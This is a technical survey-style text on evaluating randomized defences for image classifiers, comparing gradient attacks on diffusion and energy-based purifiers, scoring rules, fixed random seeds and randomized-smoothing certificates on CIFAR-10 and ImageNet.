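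The defence of Hill and colleagues uses an energy-based model, a network that assigns each image a number $U(x)$, which is low for realistic images. Each cleaning step, called a Langevin step, moves the image slightly towards lower energy and adds noise:

$$X_{k+1} = X_k - \frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla U(X_k) + \tau Z_k,$$

where $\tau$ is the step size and $Z_k$ is Gaussian noise. Runs of up to 100 steps gave almost no robustness, so the defence uses 1,500.

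### Attacks without the exact gradient

To compute the gradient, a white-box attacker has to backpropagate through every cleaning step. Backpropagation normally keeps all of a network's internal signals in memory, and the network runs 100 or 1,500 times per draw. In *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025), tracking five denoising steps of a 2 GB model took up to 25 GB. At that rate, 100 steps would take about 460 GB. For years, attackers therefore used substitutes for the gradient that needed less memory.

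BPDA needs the least compute of these attacks. It uses a substitute backward pass that usually treats the cleaning as leaving the image unchanged. The attacker cleans $x$ to get $z = T(x)$, computes the gradient $\nabla_z L(f(z),y)$ at the cleaned image, and applies it to $x$. This works if the two images are nearly the same. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that blurring and JPEG compression meet this condition, whereas diffusion purifiers make large, structured changes even to unattacked images.

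Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method to attack DiffPure. It solves a second equation that retraces the path from the cleaned image back to the noisy one and computes the gradient along the way. The attacker doesn't need to store the path, but retracing it introduces numerical errors. Under this attack, with a budget of 8/255, DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

A third method computes the gradient through a shortened version of the defence, known as the surrogate process. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) makes each denoising step five times as long, so DiffPure needs 20 steps instead of 100 and ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. The gradient is exact for the shortened defence, which differs slightly from the original.

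Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, changed the loss. They were concerned that the gradient of the classification loss would vanish or explode on its way through thousands of layers, so they added a term that acts at intermediate steps:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[w_t\, d(x_t, x'_t)\big].$$

Here $x_t$ is the image at noise level $t$ while the defence adds noise, $x'_t$ is the image at the same level while the defence removes noise, $d$ is the distance between them, and $w_t$ and $\lambda$ are weights. Raising this distance makes the model reconstruct the image badly. Kang and colleagues reported 46.88% accuracy for DiffPure, 24 percentage points below the adjoint result.

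### Gradient checkpointing

An attacker can get the exact gradient without storing every internal signal by computing each step twice. This technique, gradient checkpointing, works as follows:

1. Run the whole purification without tracking gradients, and save only the image and the noise at each step.
2. Classify the cleaned image and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to it.
3. Load the image saved before the last step, repeat that step with gradient tracking on, and pass the gradient back through it.
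4. Discard the step's internal signals and do the same for the step before, until the gradient reaches the original image.

Each pass through step 3 applies the chain rule once:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t-1}}\,\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial x_t}.$$

Only one step's internal signals are in memory at any time. The saved images take up little room, about 18 MB for 1,500 CIFAR-10 images stored as 32-bit numbers. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) found that the method roughly doubled the running time on an energy-based purifier, where ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory beyond 150 steps.

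Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found errors in earlier implementations of checkpointing. In one, rounding made the repeated steps use very slightly different time values from the originals, and the discrepancy built up. In a test on one CIFAR-10 image, the resulting error after 100 steps was as large as the correct gradient. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) had also used checkpointing and found 62.11% accuracy for DiffPure. Kassis and colleagues got 48.05% with the same classifier and only ten attack steps. They attribute the lower figure to their corrected gradients, although they also averaged 128 draws per step, far more than the usual 10 to 20.

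Another error affects attacks on purifiers that use the original image to guide the denoising. MimicDiffusion, for example, starts from pure noise, so the image influences the result only through this guidance. The guidance is a gradient, so the attack must differentiate it a second time, which standard software does not do by default. The attack therefore received no useful gradient, and MimicDiffusion's designers reported 92.67% accuracy. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing term and reduced accuracy to 25.78%, even when the defence took a majority vote over 128 draws.

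A practical safeguard is to compare each repeated step with the saved image it should reproduce. Kassis and colleagues did this for every step. Du and colleagues checked that their gradients matched those from ordinary backpropagation to within about one part in a million.

### Exact gradients against three purifiers

In a study published in May 2026, Du and colleagues attacked two diffusion purifiers, DiffPure and one that uses a discrete-time model, as well as a version of the energy-based defence that Hill had helped design. They used the same 510 CIFAR-10 images throughout, with 100 attack steps, 20 draws per step and a budget of 8/255. The undefended classifier was right on 95.10% of the images before any attack.

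The attack saved one adversarial image for each original. The team then cleaned that image 50 more times, averaged the logits and took the top class. This approximates the classifier's average output over the random cleaning and avoids counting a chance misclassification during the search as a success. All the figures in the table come from this procedure.

| Defence | No attack | BPDA | PGD, exact gradients | Auto-PGD, exact gradients |
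|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 93.33% | 86.08% | 41.76% | 42.75% |
| Discrete-time diffusion | 90.79% | 76.47% | 35.48% | 35.29% |
| Energy-based, smooth | 84.51% | 49.80% | 6.08% | 6.08% |

The BPDA and PGD columns differ only in the gradient used, which accounts for a gap of more than 40 percentage points in every row. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, PGD with exact gradients left accuracies of 77.65%, 68.23% and 41.76%.

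The 42.75% is less directly comparable with the original 70.64% for DiffPure, because Nie and colleagues used other test images and a single draw. The difference in scoring explains little of the gap, since Du and colleagues measured 45.69% on one draw, still 25 points below the original figure. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255 and 50 attack steps, accuracy fell to 22% for a ResNet-50 and 34% for a WideResNet, compared with the 40.93% and 44.39% that Nie and colleagues had reported. The 22% and 34% were measured on 100 images, so each has a standard error of four or five points.

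Du and colleagues also trained the discrete-time model on other data. A purifier trained on photographs of food kept 7.65% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. One trained on CINIC-10, which combines images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, kept 37.89%, about the same as the purifier trained on CIFAR-10.

#### When the exact gradient is no better than BPDA

The 6.08% for the energy-based defence does not apply to the network that Hill and colleagues originally tested. Du and colleagues retrained it with a smooth activation function, and the reason lies in the Langevin step. Differentiating that step gives

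$$\frac{\partial X_{k+1}}{\partial X_k} = I - \frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla^2 U(X_k),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\nabla^2 U$ holds the second derivatives of the energy. The original network used leaky ReLU, an activation function made of two straight lines. Its energy therefore consists of flat pieces joined at kinks, and the second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the kinks. Every step then has the identity as its derivative, and the exact gradient through all 1,500 steps is the BPDA gradient.

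That gradient still misleads the attacker. The slope $\nabla U$ jumps at each kink, so the cleaned image can jump when the input changes slightly. When an output jumps like this, averaging the gradients of separate random draws does not give the gradient of the average loss. Checkpointing cannot help, because it reproduces the same uninformative gradient and takes more computation.

The smooth version rounds off the kinks in the original. Under BPDA with an adaptive step size, the smooth version kept 55.10% accuracy and the original kept 53.50%, so the two look about equally robust to this weaker attack. The original is probably as vulnerable as the smooth version, but nobody has shown this. A simple test would be to run the images that fooled the smooth version through the original.

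### Scoring saved images again

Du and colleagues also ran three older attacks on DiffPure and scored the resulting images with fresh random draws. The table shows these results beside the published figures, which were measured on different sets of images. The surrogate figure is the one Kassis and colleagues quote.

| Attack on DiffPure | As published | 1 fresh draw | 50 fresh draws |
|---|---|---|---|
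| Adjoint method | 70.64% | 88.33% | 91.67% |
| DiffAttack | 46.88% | 55.49% | 61.57% |
| Surrogate process | 48.28% | 50.39% | 50.59% |
| Exact gradients, Auto-PGD | – | 45.69% | 42.75% |

DiffAttack's published 46.88% is only four points above the exact-gradient result, apparently because two errors nearly cancelled out. Its gradients were too weak, which made the defence look stronger, but its scoring made the defence look weaker. Du and colleagues attribute the scoring error to counting a success as soon as one random draw gave a wrong answer during the attack. The two results also used different test images, which may explain part of the gap.

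The defence did better against DiffAttack when scored on 50 draws instead of one, but worse against the exact-gradient attack. Many of DiffAttack's images probably fooled the classifier on only a minority of draws, so averaging restored the right answer. The exact-gradient attack's measured lead over DiffAttack therefore depends on the scoring rule, at ten points on one draw and 19 on 50.

By this measure, the adjoint attack barely reduced accuracy, from 93.33% to 91.67% on a sample of 100 images. The surrogate process was much more effective and took four minutes per image, compared with 18 for exact gradients and 23 for the adjoint method. However, accuracy on clean images was only 87.06% in the surrogate test, which Du and colleagues attributed to the shortened denoising. The 50.59% result may therefore be for a slightly weaker defence than DiffPure.

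To measure the variation between runs, Du and colleagues ran three trials on the same 60 images. With one draw per image, DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%, with a standard deviation of 5.36 points. With 50 draws, it was 55.00%, 56.67% and 58.33%, with a standard deviation of 1.67. Each image accounts for 1.67 points, so the extra draws reduced the gap between the highest and lowest results from six images to two.

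With 60 images, the choice of test images alone gives a standard error of about six points. The 50-draw average of 56.67% is 15 points above the result for the same kind of attack on all 510 images, a larger gap than chance would usually produce.

### One defence, from 17% to 48%

Kassis and colleagues evaluated DiffPure under several scoring rules, always with exact gradients and 256 CIFAR-10 images. They used WideResNet classifiers of two sizes and ran the attacks for 10 to 100 steps.

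| What counts as a successful attack | Classifier | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Final image wrong on one draw | Smaller | 48.05% |
| Final image wrong on any of 20 draws | Smaller | 30.86% |
| Final image wrong on any of 20 draws | Larger | 35.16% |
| Wrong on any of 10 draws, at any attack step | Larger | 17.19% |
| Majority of 10 draws wrong | Larger | 39.45% |
| Majority of 128 draws wrong | Larger | 47.72% |

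The lowest figure comes from a rule that Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) used in *DiffHammer* to represent an attacker who can resubmit an image. They argued that scoring on one draw understates this risk, and Kassis and colleagues agree. But ten draws at each of 100 attack steps give up to 1,000 chances for an error, while an attacker who is blocked after ten attempts has only ten. Kassis and colleagues give DiffPure's clean accuracy under this rule as 89.06%, but they measured it on a single draw, so the effect of chance errors is unknown.

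The BPDA results suggest that this effect is large. BPDA looked like a strong attack under the any-draw rule, where it left DiffPure with 32.81% accuracy, but it left 72.27% under a majority vote of ten.

Voting does not entirely prevent false successes, because these attacks also stop at their first success, and a vote of ten goes wrong by chance more often than a vote of 128. Some of the rise from 39.45% to 47.72% may therefore reflect fewer false successes. Kassis and colleagues treat the rise as a benefit of voting and recommend that defenders use it. On their hardware, cleaning an image ten times in parallel took 6.5 seconds, compared with 5.3 seconds for cleaning it once.

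The two studies' results are closer when their rules are similar. On one draw with the same classifier, Kassis and colleagues found 48.05% and Du and colleagues found 45.69%. With many draws, the figures were 47.72% and 42.75%, but the classifiers differed. One team also counted votes, while the other averaged logits. Both gaps are within the sampling error of a few hundred images. Liu and Wei list another re-evaluation at 45.83%. They also list 16.8% for a test that controls the random numbers, which is a different threat model.

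#### Whether special attacks are needed

Wang and colleagues also argued that averaging gradients over all draws weakens an attack, because some draws are much easier to fool and the others pull the average in unhelpful directions. Their attack, DiffHammer, therefore concentrates on the vulnerable draws. Kassis and colleagues reran it with corrected gradients and concluded that neither it nor DiffAttack improves on a standard attack. When DiffPure classified by majority vote over ten draws, DiffHammer left it with 38.28% accuracy, while DiffAttack and the standard attack both left 39.45%. On GDMP, a guided purifier, DiffHammer did clearly worse, leaving 25.39% accuracy where the standard attack left 16.8%.

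Under the any-draw rule, however, DiffHammer lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 10.16%, versus 17.19% for the standard attack. Kassis and colleagues dismiss such differences as random variation. But the gap is 18 images out of 256, a little over two standard errors, and an attack that targets vulnerable draws should do best under a rule that requires only one error. DiffHammer showed no such advantage on GDMP, so it is still unclear whether the difference is real.

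Majority voting also fails when the attacker isn't bound by the usual maximum change per pixel. Kassis and colleagues designed an attack that spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels and limits them by a measure of visible difference. Noise masks such changes less easily. Against this attack, DiffPure kept about 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 128 votes per image. This figure isn't directly comparable with results at 8/255, because the permitted changes differ.

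### How designers test newer purifiers

Designers of new purifiers still test them with very different attacks. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports 69.08% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 against a 20-step BPDA attack that uses the same random seed as the defence. Sharing the seed removes random error, but the gradient is still approximate, and more steps cannot correct a gradient that points the wrong way. The 69.08% is weak evidence of robustness, because the smooth energy-based defence lost 44 points when exact gradients replaced BPDA.

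*NADD* (2026) uses the surrogate process with 20 draws per step on 512 images, and describes this process as the most precise way to approximate the gradient. The surrogate process is much better than BPDA but weaker than exact gradients. Kassis and colleagues found that DiffPure's accuracy, by majority vote of ten, was 43.75% against the surrogate process and 39.45% against exact gradients. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses exact gradients with 200 steps and 20 draws per step, the most demanding settings of the three.

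Even a short purifier is hard to evaluate. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack on a version with nine denoising steps, few enough for ordinary backpropagation. The attack ran for two days on two data-centre graphics cards and reduced worst-case accuracy on 64 initially correctly classified images to 14.1%, or nine images. Some of the other 55 may have been misclassified by chance, because the purifier's output varied so much that the classifier sometimes misread images it otherwise got right.

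## Whether the noise itself makes the network robust

A stochastic defence can resist a strong attack for reasons that have little to do with randomness, such as adversarial training or a good denoiser. In 2022, two teams tried to isolate the effect of the randomness and reached opposite conclusions. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, argued that it gives a network some protection that an attacker can reduce but never remove. Gao and colleagues argued that the apparent protection comes from the network's mistakes, and that it fades once training has made the network insensitive to the noise.

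### The angle between attack and prediction

An attacker computes a perturbation on one set of draws, and the defender classifies the result on another. Each set has its own decision boundary, so the shortest way across the attacker's boundary is usually not the shortest way across the defender's. Däubener and Fischer describe this mismatch as an angle. Let $f_c$ be the score of class $c$, averaged over the defender's draws, and let $\alpha_c$ be the angle between the perturbation $\delta$ and the direction in which the true class $y$ loses its lead over class $c$ fastest. Suppose the scores are linear in the input and both sets of draws classify the original image correctly. The attack then fails if and only if every wrong class $c$ has either $\cos\alpha_c \le 0$ or

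$$\frac{f_y(x)-f_c(x)}{\|\nabla_x (f_y-f_c)(x)\|_2\,\cos\alpha_c} > \|\delta\|_2 .$$

The left side is the distance to the defender's boundary along the direction of the attack. It equals the shortest distance to the boundary when the angle is zero, and it grows without limit as the angle approaches 90 degrees.

Suppose a network takes two input values and its noise has two equally likely draws. Each draw gives a straight decision boundary at distance 1 from the input, and the shortest routes to the two boundaries are 60 degrees apart. The attacker has an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.2. A perturbation aimed straight at the first boundary crosses it but moves only $1.2\cos 60° = 0.6$ towards the second, so it fails on half of all predictions. If the attacker averages the two gradients instead, the perturbation points midway between the two routes, 30 degrees from each. It then moves $1.2\cos 30° \approx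 1.04$ towards each boundary and crosses both.

More attack draws should therefore make an attack stronger, and they did in nearly all of Däubener and Fischer's experiments. The number of prediction draws hardly mattered. The experiments used small networks on FashionMNIST (28 × 28 greyscale pictures of clothing) and wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with dropout left on at prediction. The table gives accuracy under a one-step attack that averaged 100 draws.

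| Network | 1 prediction draw | 10 draws | 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 35.76% | 36.30% | 36.50% |
| Random weights, trained by maximum likelihood | 44.67% | 47.23% | 47.96% |
| Input noise, variance 0.05 | 36.15% | 36.06% | 35.91% |
| Input noise, variance 0.1 | 40.63% | 39.93% | 39.67% |
| Dropout of 0.3 (CIFAR-10) | 42.64% | 42.69% | 42.82% |
| Dropout of 0.6 (CIFAR-10) | 47.18% | 47.01% | 47.02% |

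The second network gained 3.3 points, but extra draws also raised its accuracy on clean images, from 79.2% to 85.7%.

One-step attacks are weak, so these accuracies are a poor measure of how robust the networks are. Däubener and Fischer repeated some of the tests with 100 steps of PGD. Accuracy fell further, but more draws per step still helped the attacker, and the network with more variable predictions still did better than its less variable counterpart. That comparison between networks is the main evidence that noise protects them, but it is indirect because the networks in each pair also differed in their training or dropout rate, and none was compared with an otherwise identical network without noise.

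The largest network they tested was adversarially trained for CIFAR-100 (the same kind of images as CIFAR-10, in 100 classes). They then added random weights in its last layer. Its accuracy under attack fell from 48.0% with one attack draw to 45.0% with five and 43.9% with ten, and was still falling when the test stopped.

### Whether the angle survives averaging

Däubener and Fischer point out that an angle remains even if the attacker averages infinitely many draws, because the defender's draw is still random. They conclude that extra attack draws cannot fully cancel the advantage of randomness. However, the condition above depends on the cosine multiplied by the length of the defender's gradient, and these two change together. Let $\mu$ be the average, over all draws, of the direction in which the true class loses its lead. Däubener and Fischer's own derivation gives

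$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_x(f_y-f_c)\|_2\cos\alpha_c\big] = \Big\langle \mu,\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\delta}{\|\delta\|_2}\Big]\Big\rangle .$$

The number of prediction draws does not appear on the right-hand side of the equation. They used this to explain why it has so little effect on robustness, but the equation also shows a limit to how much the angle can help the defender. As the attacker adds draws, $\delta$ aligns with $\mu$, and the product approaches $\|\mu\|_2$, which is the slope an attacker would exploit on the expected, non-random classifier.

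Suppose the gradient from a single noise draw has length 10 and the mean gradient has length 1. The rest of the single-draw gradient is noise spread evenly over thousands of pixel values. The table shows the typical angle and the product, which measures how fast the attack reduces the true class's lead.

| Attack draws | Prediction draws | Angle | Gradient length | Length × cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
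| 1 | 1 | 89° | 10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1 | 86° | 10 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 100 | 60° | 1.4 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 84° | 10 | 0.995 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 8° | 1.005 | 0.995 |

The angle almost disappears when both the attacker and the defender average many draws. It stays at 84 degrees when only the attacker does, yet the attack works just as well on average. This is because a single draw's gradient is long mainly due to a component unrelated to the attack, and moving at right angles to that component neither helps nor hurts. The component does make individual predictions scatter around the average, so a single draw will get some images wrong that a vote over many draws would get right, and some right that the vote would get wrong. If these roughly balance, robust accuracy stays flat as the number of prediction draws increases, as it did for most of the networks that Däubener and Fischer tested.

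The angle is therefore an obstacle to attackers who use too few draws. A short mean gradient can remain an obstacle even to those who use enough. In the example, an attacker who knew the coming draw could exploit a slope of 10, but one who has to fool all draws with the same perturbation can exploit only a slope of 1. Whether this is an improvement depends on the noise-free twin's slope. If that is also 1, the noise has only added work for the attacker.

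### A network that learns to ignore its noise

Gao and colleagues call a classifier $F$ invariant to a random transformation $t_\theta$ if $F(t_\theta(x)) = F(x)$ for every input $x$ and every setting $\theta$ of the random numbers. An invariant classifier gives the same labels with the defence as without it, so every adversarial example for the undefended network still works. Designers nevertheless push their networks towards invariance by training on noisy images and often by taking a vote over several predictions, because noise otherwise greatly reduces accuracy on clean images.

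Their toy problem, in which a classifier looks only at the sign of a single number, shows the trade-off in four stages. The noise has a mean of 1, so it shifts the inputs. Retraining shifts the classifier's threshold by 1 to match, and a majority vote removes the remaining randomness. Among inputs that were correct before the attack, the share that stays correct after retraining is

$$\frac{\Phi\big((1-\epsilon)/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}\big)}{\Phi\big(1/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}\big)},$$

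where $\epsilon$ is the budget, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise and $\Phi$ the normal distribution function. The table takes $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$. Gao and colleagues give formulas for the share in the third column. The last column is a further calculation from those formulas, which multiplies that share by clean accuracy.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct inputs that stay correct | All inputs that are correct and stay correct |
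|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise added, then retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Retrained, with a majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Noise improves robustness slightly by the measure that Gao and colleagues use, but retraining and voting remove the improvement. When robustness is measured over all inputs, noise never improves it, because the noise causes more errors than it prevents. Gao and colleagues therefore describe the observed robustness as a by-product of these errors, and contrast it with the robustness that adversarial training provides.

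They looked for the same trade-off in real networks by fine-tuning a ResNet-34 on images that the defence had already randomised. They used Imagenette, perturbations of up to 8/255 and a majority vote over 500 random draws. With up to six of BaRT's random transformations, fine-tuning brought clean accuracy above 90% and the attack success rate close to 100%. Gaussian noise gave a less extreme result. At noise levels of 0.3 and above, targeted attacks almost never worked before fine-tuning and worked far more often afterwards.

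A rise in attack success could mean that the network became easier to fool or that its gradients became easier to follow, and these experiments do not separate the two. The low success rates before fine-tuning may reflect poor recognition of noisy images more than resistance to attack, because a network that can barely recognise such images is also hard to steer towards a chosen class. The fine-tuning used ordinary noisy images, not adversarial ones, so the results don't show what noise does for a network that already has some robustness from adversarial training.

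### Where the two arguments conflict

The toy problem leaves out the effect of the angle, which Däubener and Fischer analyse. It has only one input number, so every draw's gradient points the same way and a single draw is enough to find the best direction. Däubener and Fischer take the gradients as given and don't examine what happens to them when training makes a network less sensitive to its noise, which is the effect the toy problem is about.

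Gao and colleagues and Däubener and Fischer seem to disagree about voting. The former find that it removes the protection, and the latter find that it makes no difference. Much of this disagreement comes from which inputs are counted when measuring accuracy. When accuracy is measured over all inputs, voting in the toy problem raises it by five points under attack and by eight on clean inputs. Voting similarly raised the accuracy of the maximum-likelihood network in the FashionMNIST tests by three points under attack and nearly seven on clean images. The other networks gained little on either.

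The conflict is over whether a vote reproduces the undefended classifier. In the toy problem it does, because the boundary is a single point and the noise is symmetric around it after retraining. Deep networks have curved boundaries, so the vote can differ from the original network. Suppose a network misreads a narrow band of inputs, 0.1 wide, inside a large region that it reads correctly. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, an image from the middle of the band stays in the band on only 8% of draws, so a vote corrects the error. An attacker who pushes an image into the band therefore fools the undefended network but not the vote. The toy problem excludes such cases because its undefended classifier is already the best possible.

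Noise could therefore help in two ways. Averaging over the noise can produce a better classifier, and this benefit doesn't depend on secrecy because the averaged classifier is deterministic. Unpredictable noise can also stop an attacker from tailoring the perturbation to the specific noise that will be drawn. Fixing the random seed removes the second benefit but keeps much of the first.

### What happens when the seed is fixed

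Against an attacker who has one attempt and finds the best possible perturbation, a secret draw can never hurt the defender. Let $c(\delta,z)$ be 1 if the network classifies the perturbed image correctly on draw $z$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\min_{\delta\in S}\ \mathbb{E}_z[c(\delta,z)]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\min_{\delta\in S} c(\delta,z)\Big].$$

On the left side of the inequality, one perturbation has to work for all draws, while on the right the attacker knows the draw and can choose a perturbation for it. The inequality doesn't show how large the benefit is. It also holds only for a single attempt, since an attacker who can retry gains from randomness. A measured gap between the two versions also includes any weakening of the attack by noisy gradients.

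Lucas and colleagues measured this gap for three defences in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. For randomized smoothing, the gap closed once each prediction combined about five draws. The second defence adds noise once and then cleans the image with an energy-based model. Its random and fixed-seed versions were almost equally robust at four attack sizes, whether it combined one, two or five noisy copies.

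DiffPure, by contrast, kept 67% accuracy with one fixed seed, 83% when it alternated between two seeds and 88% when it was fully random. Alternating among three seeds worked as well as full randomness.

Lucas and colleagues note that 67% is about three quarters of 88%, and conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the denoising. But accuracy also drops by 21 points when the attacker can predict the noise. Both conclusions rely on a weak attack. The 88% is barely below DiffPure's accuracy on clean images, whereas later attacks with exact, averaged gradients reduced accuracy to less than 50%. The result for three seeds is another reason for doubt. An attacker who knows all three can compute the exact expected gradient from three runs of the network, so full randomness ought to be much harder to attack. If the attack used only one run per step, most of the rise from 67% to 88% may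 come from the difficulty of following a gradient that keeps changing. Lucas and colleagues could have tested this by averaging over the three seeds, but they do not report doing so.

It is also unclear how much of the noise they fixed. They describe the noise added at the start as DiffPure's only random component, but DiffPure also adds fresh noise during denoising. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* treats the two separately and describes attacks in which the attacker knew different parts of the noise in advance. The purifier attacked was of the same kind as DiffPure but had a smaller diffusion network. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

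| Noise that the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Noise added at the start | 45.41% |
| Noise added during denoising | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

Knowing one part of the noise is not enough for an attacker, because the other part still changes the result. In a version whose denoising adds no noise, knowing the starting noise removed almost all the robustness. The team concluded that these purifiers depend mainly on randomness to keep attackers away from the most effective direction, and that their ability to remove perturbations can be weak. Lucas and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite about DiffPure.

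However, an attacker who doesn't know the particular draw can't work out the most effective direction for it, so 16.80% is not an estimate of what a better attack could achieve under the usual rules. The 47.27% figure, which comes from 20 attack steps with ten draws each, is too high. An attack with 200 steps and 20 draws per step lowered it to 41.02%, and the true figure for a secret draw could be lower still.

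The same change of settings lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 55.96% to 48.93%. Training DiffPure's diffusion model further on adversarial perturbations raised the two figures to 62.11% and 55.76%. This training also helped the smaller purifiers against attackers who knew all the noise, so at least part of their gain came from better cleaning.

Voting also tests how much the secrecy of the draw matters, because an average over many draws depends very little on any one of them. In the exact-gradient tests by Du and colleagues, averaging 50 draws instead of using one lowered DiffPure's score by only three points. The drop should have been far larger if DiffPure's robustness depended on each draw being unpredictable. The averaged classifier seems to have most of the robustness that those attacks measured, even though an attacker who knows a single draw in advance can do much more damage.

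### Draws whose gradients have little in common

A defender could try to shorten the mean gradient by training the network so that gradients from different noise draws point in unrelated directions. *DIGN* (Ye, Wang and Zhou, November 2026) reports this effect in a defence that freezes the weights of an adversarially trained network and inserts small functions before each activation. Only these functions are then trained, on attacked images with Gaussian noise of 0.1. Each prediction uses a single noise draw. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255.

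| Network | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Original network, no noise | 46.99% |
| Original network, noise added | 39.04% |
| Inserted functions trained without noise | 45.45% |
| Inserted functions trained with noise, noise on | 69.99% |
| The same network, noise off | 37.38% |
| Noise on, plus a smoothing filter | 76.11% |

Adding noise alone made the original network worse. After training, the same weights did 33 points better with the noise on than off. If this result holds up against stronger attacks, it will be the clearest case in which the noise itself makes a network robust. The comparison is slightly uneven, because AutoAttack replaces one of its two attacks with a stronger, targeted one when the network is deterministic.

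Ye and colleagues explain why noise can provide a real benefit. For a small perturbation within an $\ell_\infty$ budget $\epsilon$, an attacker who must use the same perturbation for all draws of the noise can raise the expected loss by at most about $\epsilon\|\mathbb{E}[g]\|_1$, where $g$ is the gradient for a single draw, while an attacker who knows each draw can raise it by about $\epsilon\,\mathbb{E}\|g\|_1$. The gap between these two limits is larger when the gradients for different draws are less similar. The average cosine similarity between the gradients for two draws on the same image was 0.43 when they only added noise and 0.00095 after their training. The average absolute cosine similarity after training was 0.020, not much more than the 0.014 expected for random directions in an image of this size.

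Unrelated gradients also make the attack very hard to run properly. If all the gradients are about equally long, an average cosine of 0.00095 makes the mean gradient about 3% as long as a single one. The average of 30 draws then has a cosine of only 0.17 with the true mean, and reaching 0.9 takes about 4,500 draws. Ye and colleagues tested PGD with up to 30 draws per step. Without the filter, accuracy was 74.90% with five draws, 70.33% with 20 and 68.67% with 30, and was still falling. With the filter, it fell only from 80.49% to 79.67% between five and 30 draws, but that range is narrow if the attack needs thousands.

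Their other results suggest that the gradient attacks were too weak. Against the full defence, PGD with exact gradients left 79.57% accuracy after 20 steps, and a 100-step version with a different loss left 78.26%. Square, which used only averaged scores, left 75.69%. Accuracy was 75.81% under a gradient attack that switched off the noise and treated the filter as if it did nothing. Both of these attacks did better than the attacks with full information, which is a standard warning sign of hidden gradients. Ye and colleagues instead present the similar results of these two attacks and AutoAttack as support for the defence.

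One test that needs little compute would be to take the perturbations that cut the unfiltered network's accuracy to 37.38% with its noise off, and classify the same perturbed images with the noise on. If most still work, that would show that the noise had mostly kept the attack from finding them. If most fail, the next step would be to run PGD with thousands of noise draws per step, or with many more and smaller steps.

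### What a smoothing certificate covers

An attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, while a certificate proves a minimum that no future attack can break. In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues summarize their work for a wider audience. They write that they found no evidence that random pre-processing works against white-box attackers, except for randomized smoothing as a way to certify decisions.

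The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier $g$, which labels an image by a vote over infinitely many noisy copies of it. The label cannot change within the $\ell_2$ radius $R$, but it may be wrong. The certificate doesn't cover the underlying network $f$ when $f$ runs without noise, and it no longer holds if the defence reuses noise that the attacker knows. Pinot and colleagues similarly distinguish their own theorem, which concerns the noisy network, from smoothing, which uses that network to build a new classifier.

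A single noisy prediction gets a weaker guarantee from the same mathematics. If the top class has probability $p_A$ on the original image, then after a perturbation of length $r$ its probability is still at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma\big).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, a perturbation of length 0.5 can lower $p_A$ from 0.9 to 0.61. The certified radius is 0.64 when the remaining 10% goes to one other class, so the certificate covers this perturbation and the label of $g$ cannot change. But a service that answers from one draw could be wrong 39% of the time. Noise provably protects such a service, but much less than it protects the vote.

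In practice the defender estimates $g$ from a finite number of draws, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence, and the defence may return no answer if the vote is too close. The number of draws also limits the radius that can be certified. If 100 draws all give the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.933, which certifies a radius of 0.75 at $\sigma = 0.5$. With 100,000 unanimous draws, the radius is 1.9.

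Those lengths are small compared with the usual $\ell_\infty$ budgets. A change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74, and certifying that length at $\sigma = 0.5$ requires the network to predict the top class on 99.975% of draws. On a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, a change of 4/255 has a length of 6.1, which is twelve times the noise level, and no practical number of draws could certify it. Most published noise defences make claims about $\ell_\infty$ budgets, so smoothing certificates rarely settle those claims.

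Smoothing also reverses part of the argument about invariance, because a network that keeps its label under noise has a higher $p_A$ and therefore a larger certified radius. A useful classifier cannot be exactly invariant to Gaussian noise, since the noise can turn any image into any other and all images would need the same label. A network can still be nearly invariant around natural images and have narrow regions of error close to them. In those regions, the vote corrects mistakes that the undefended network makes. A straight boundary creates no such regions. In the toy problem with zero-mean noise, an input at distance 1 from the boundary gets a certified radius of exactly 1, which is the robustness it had without noise.
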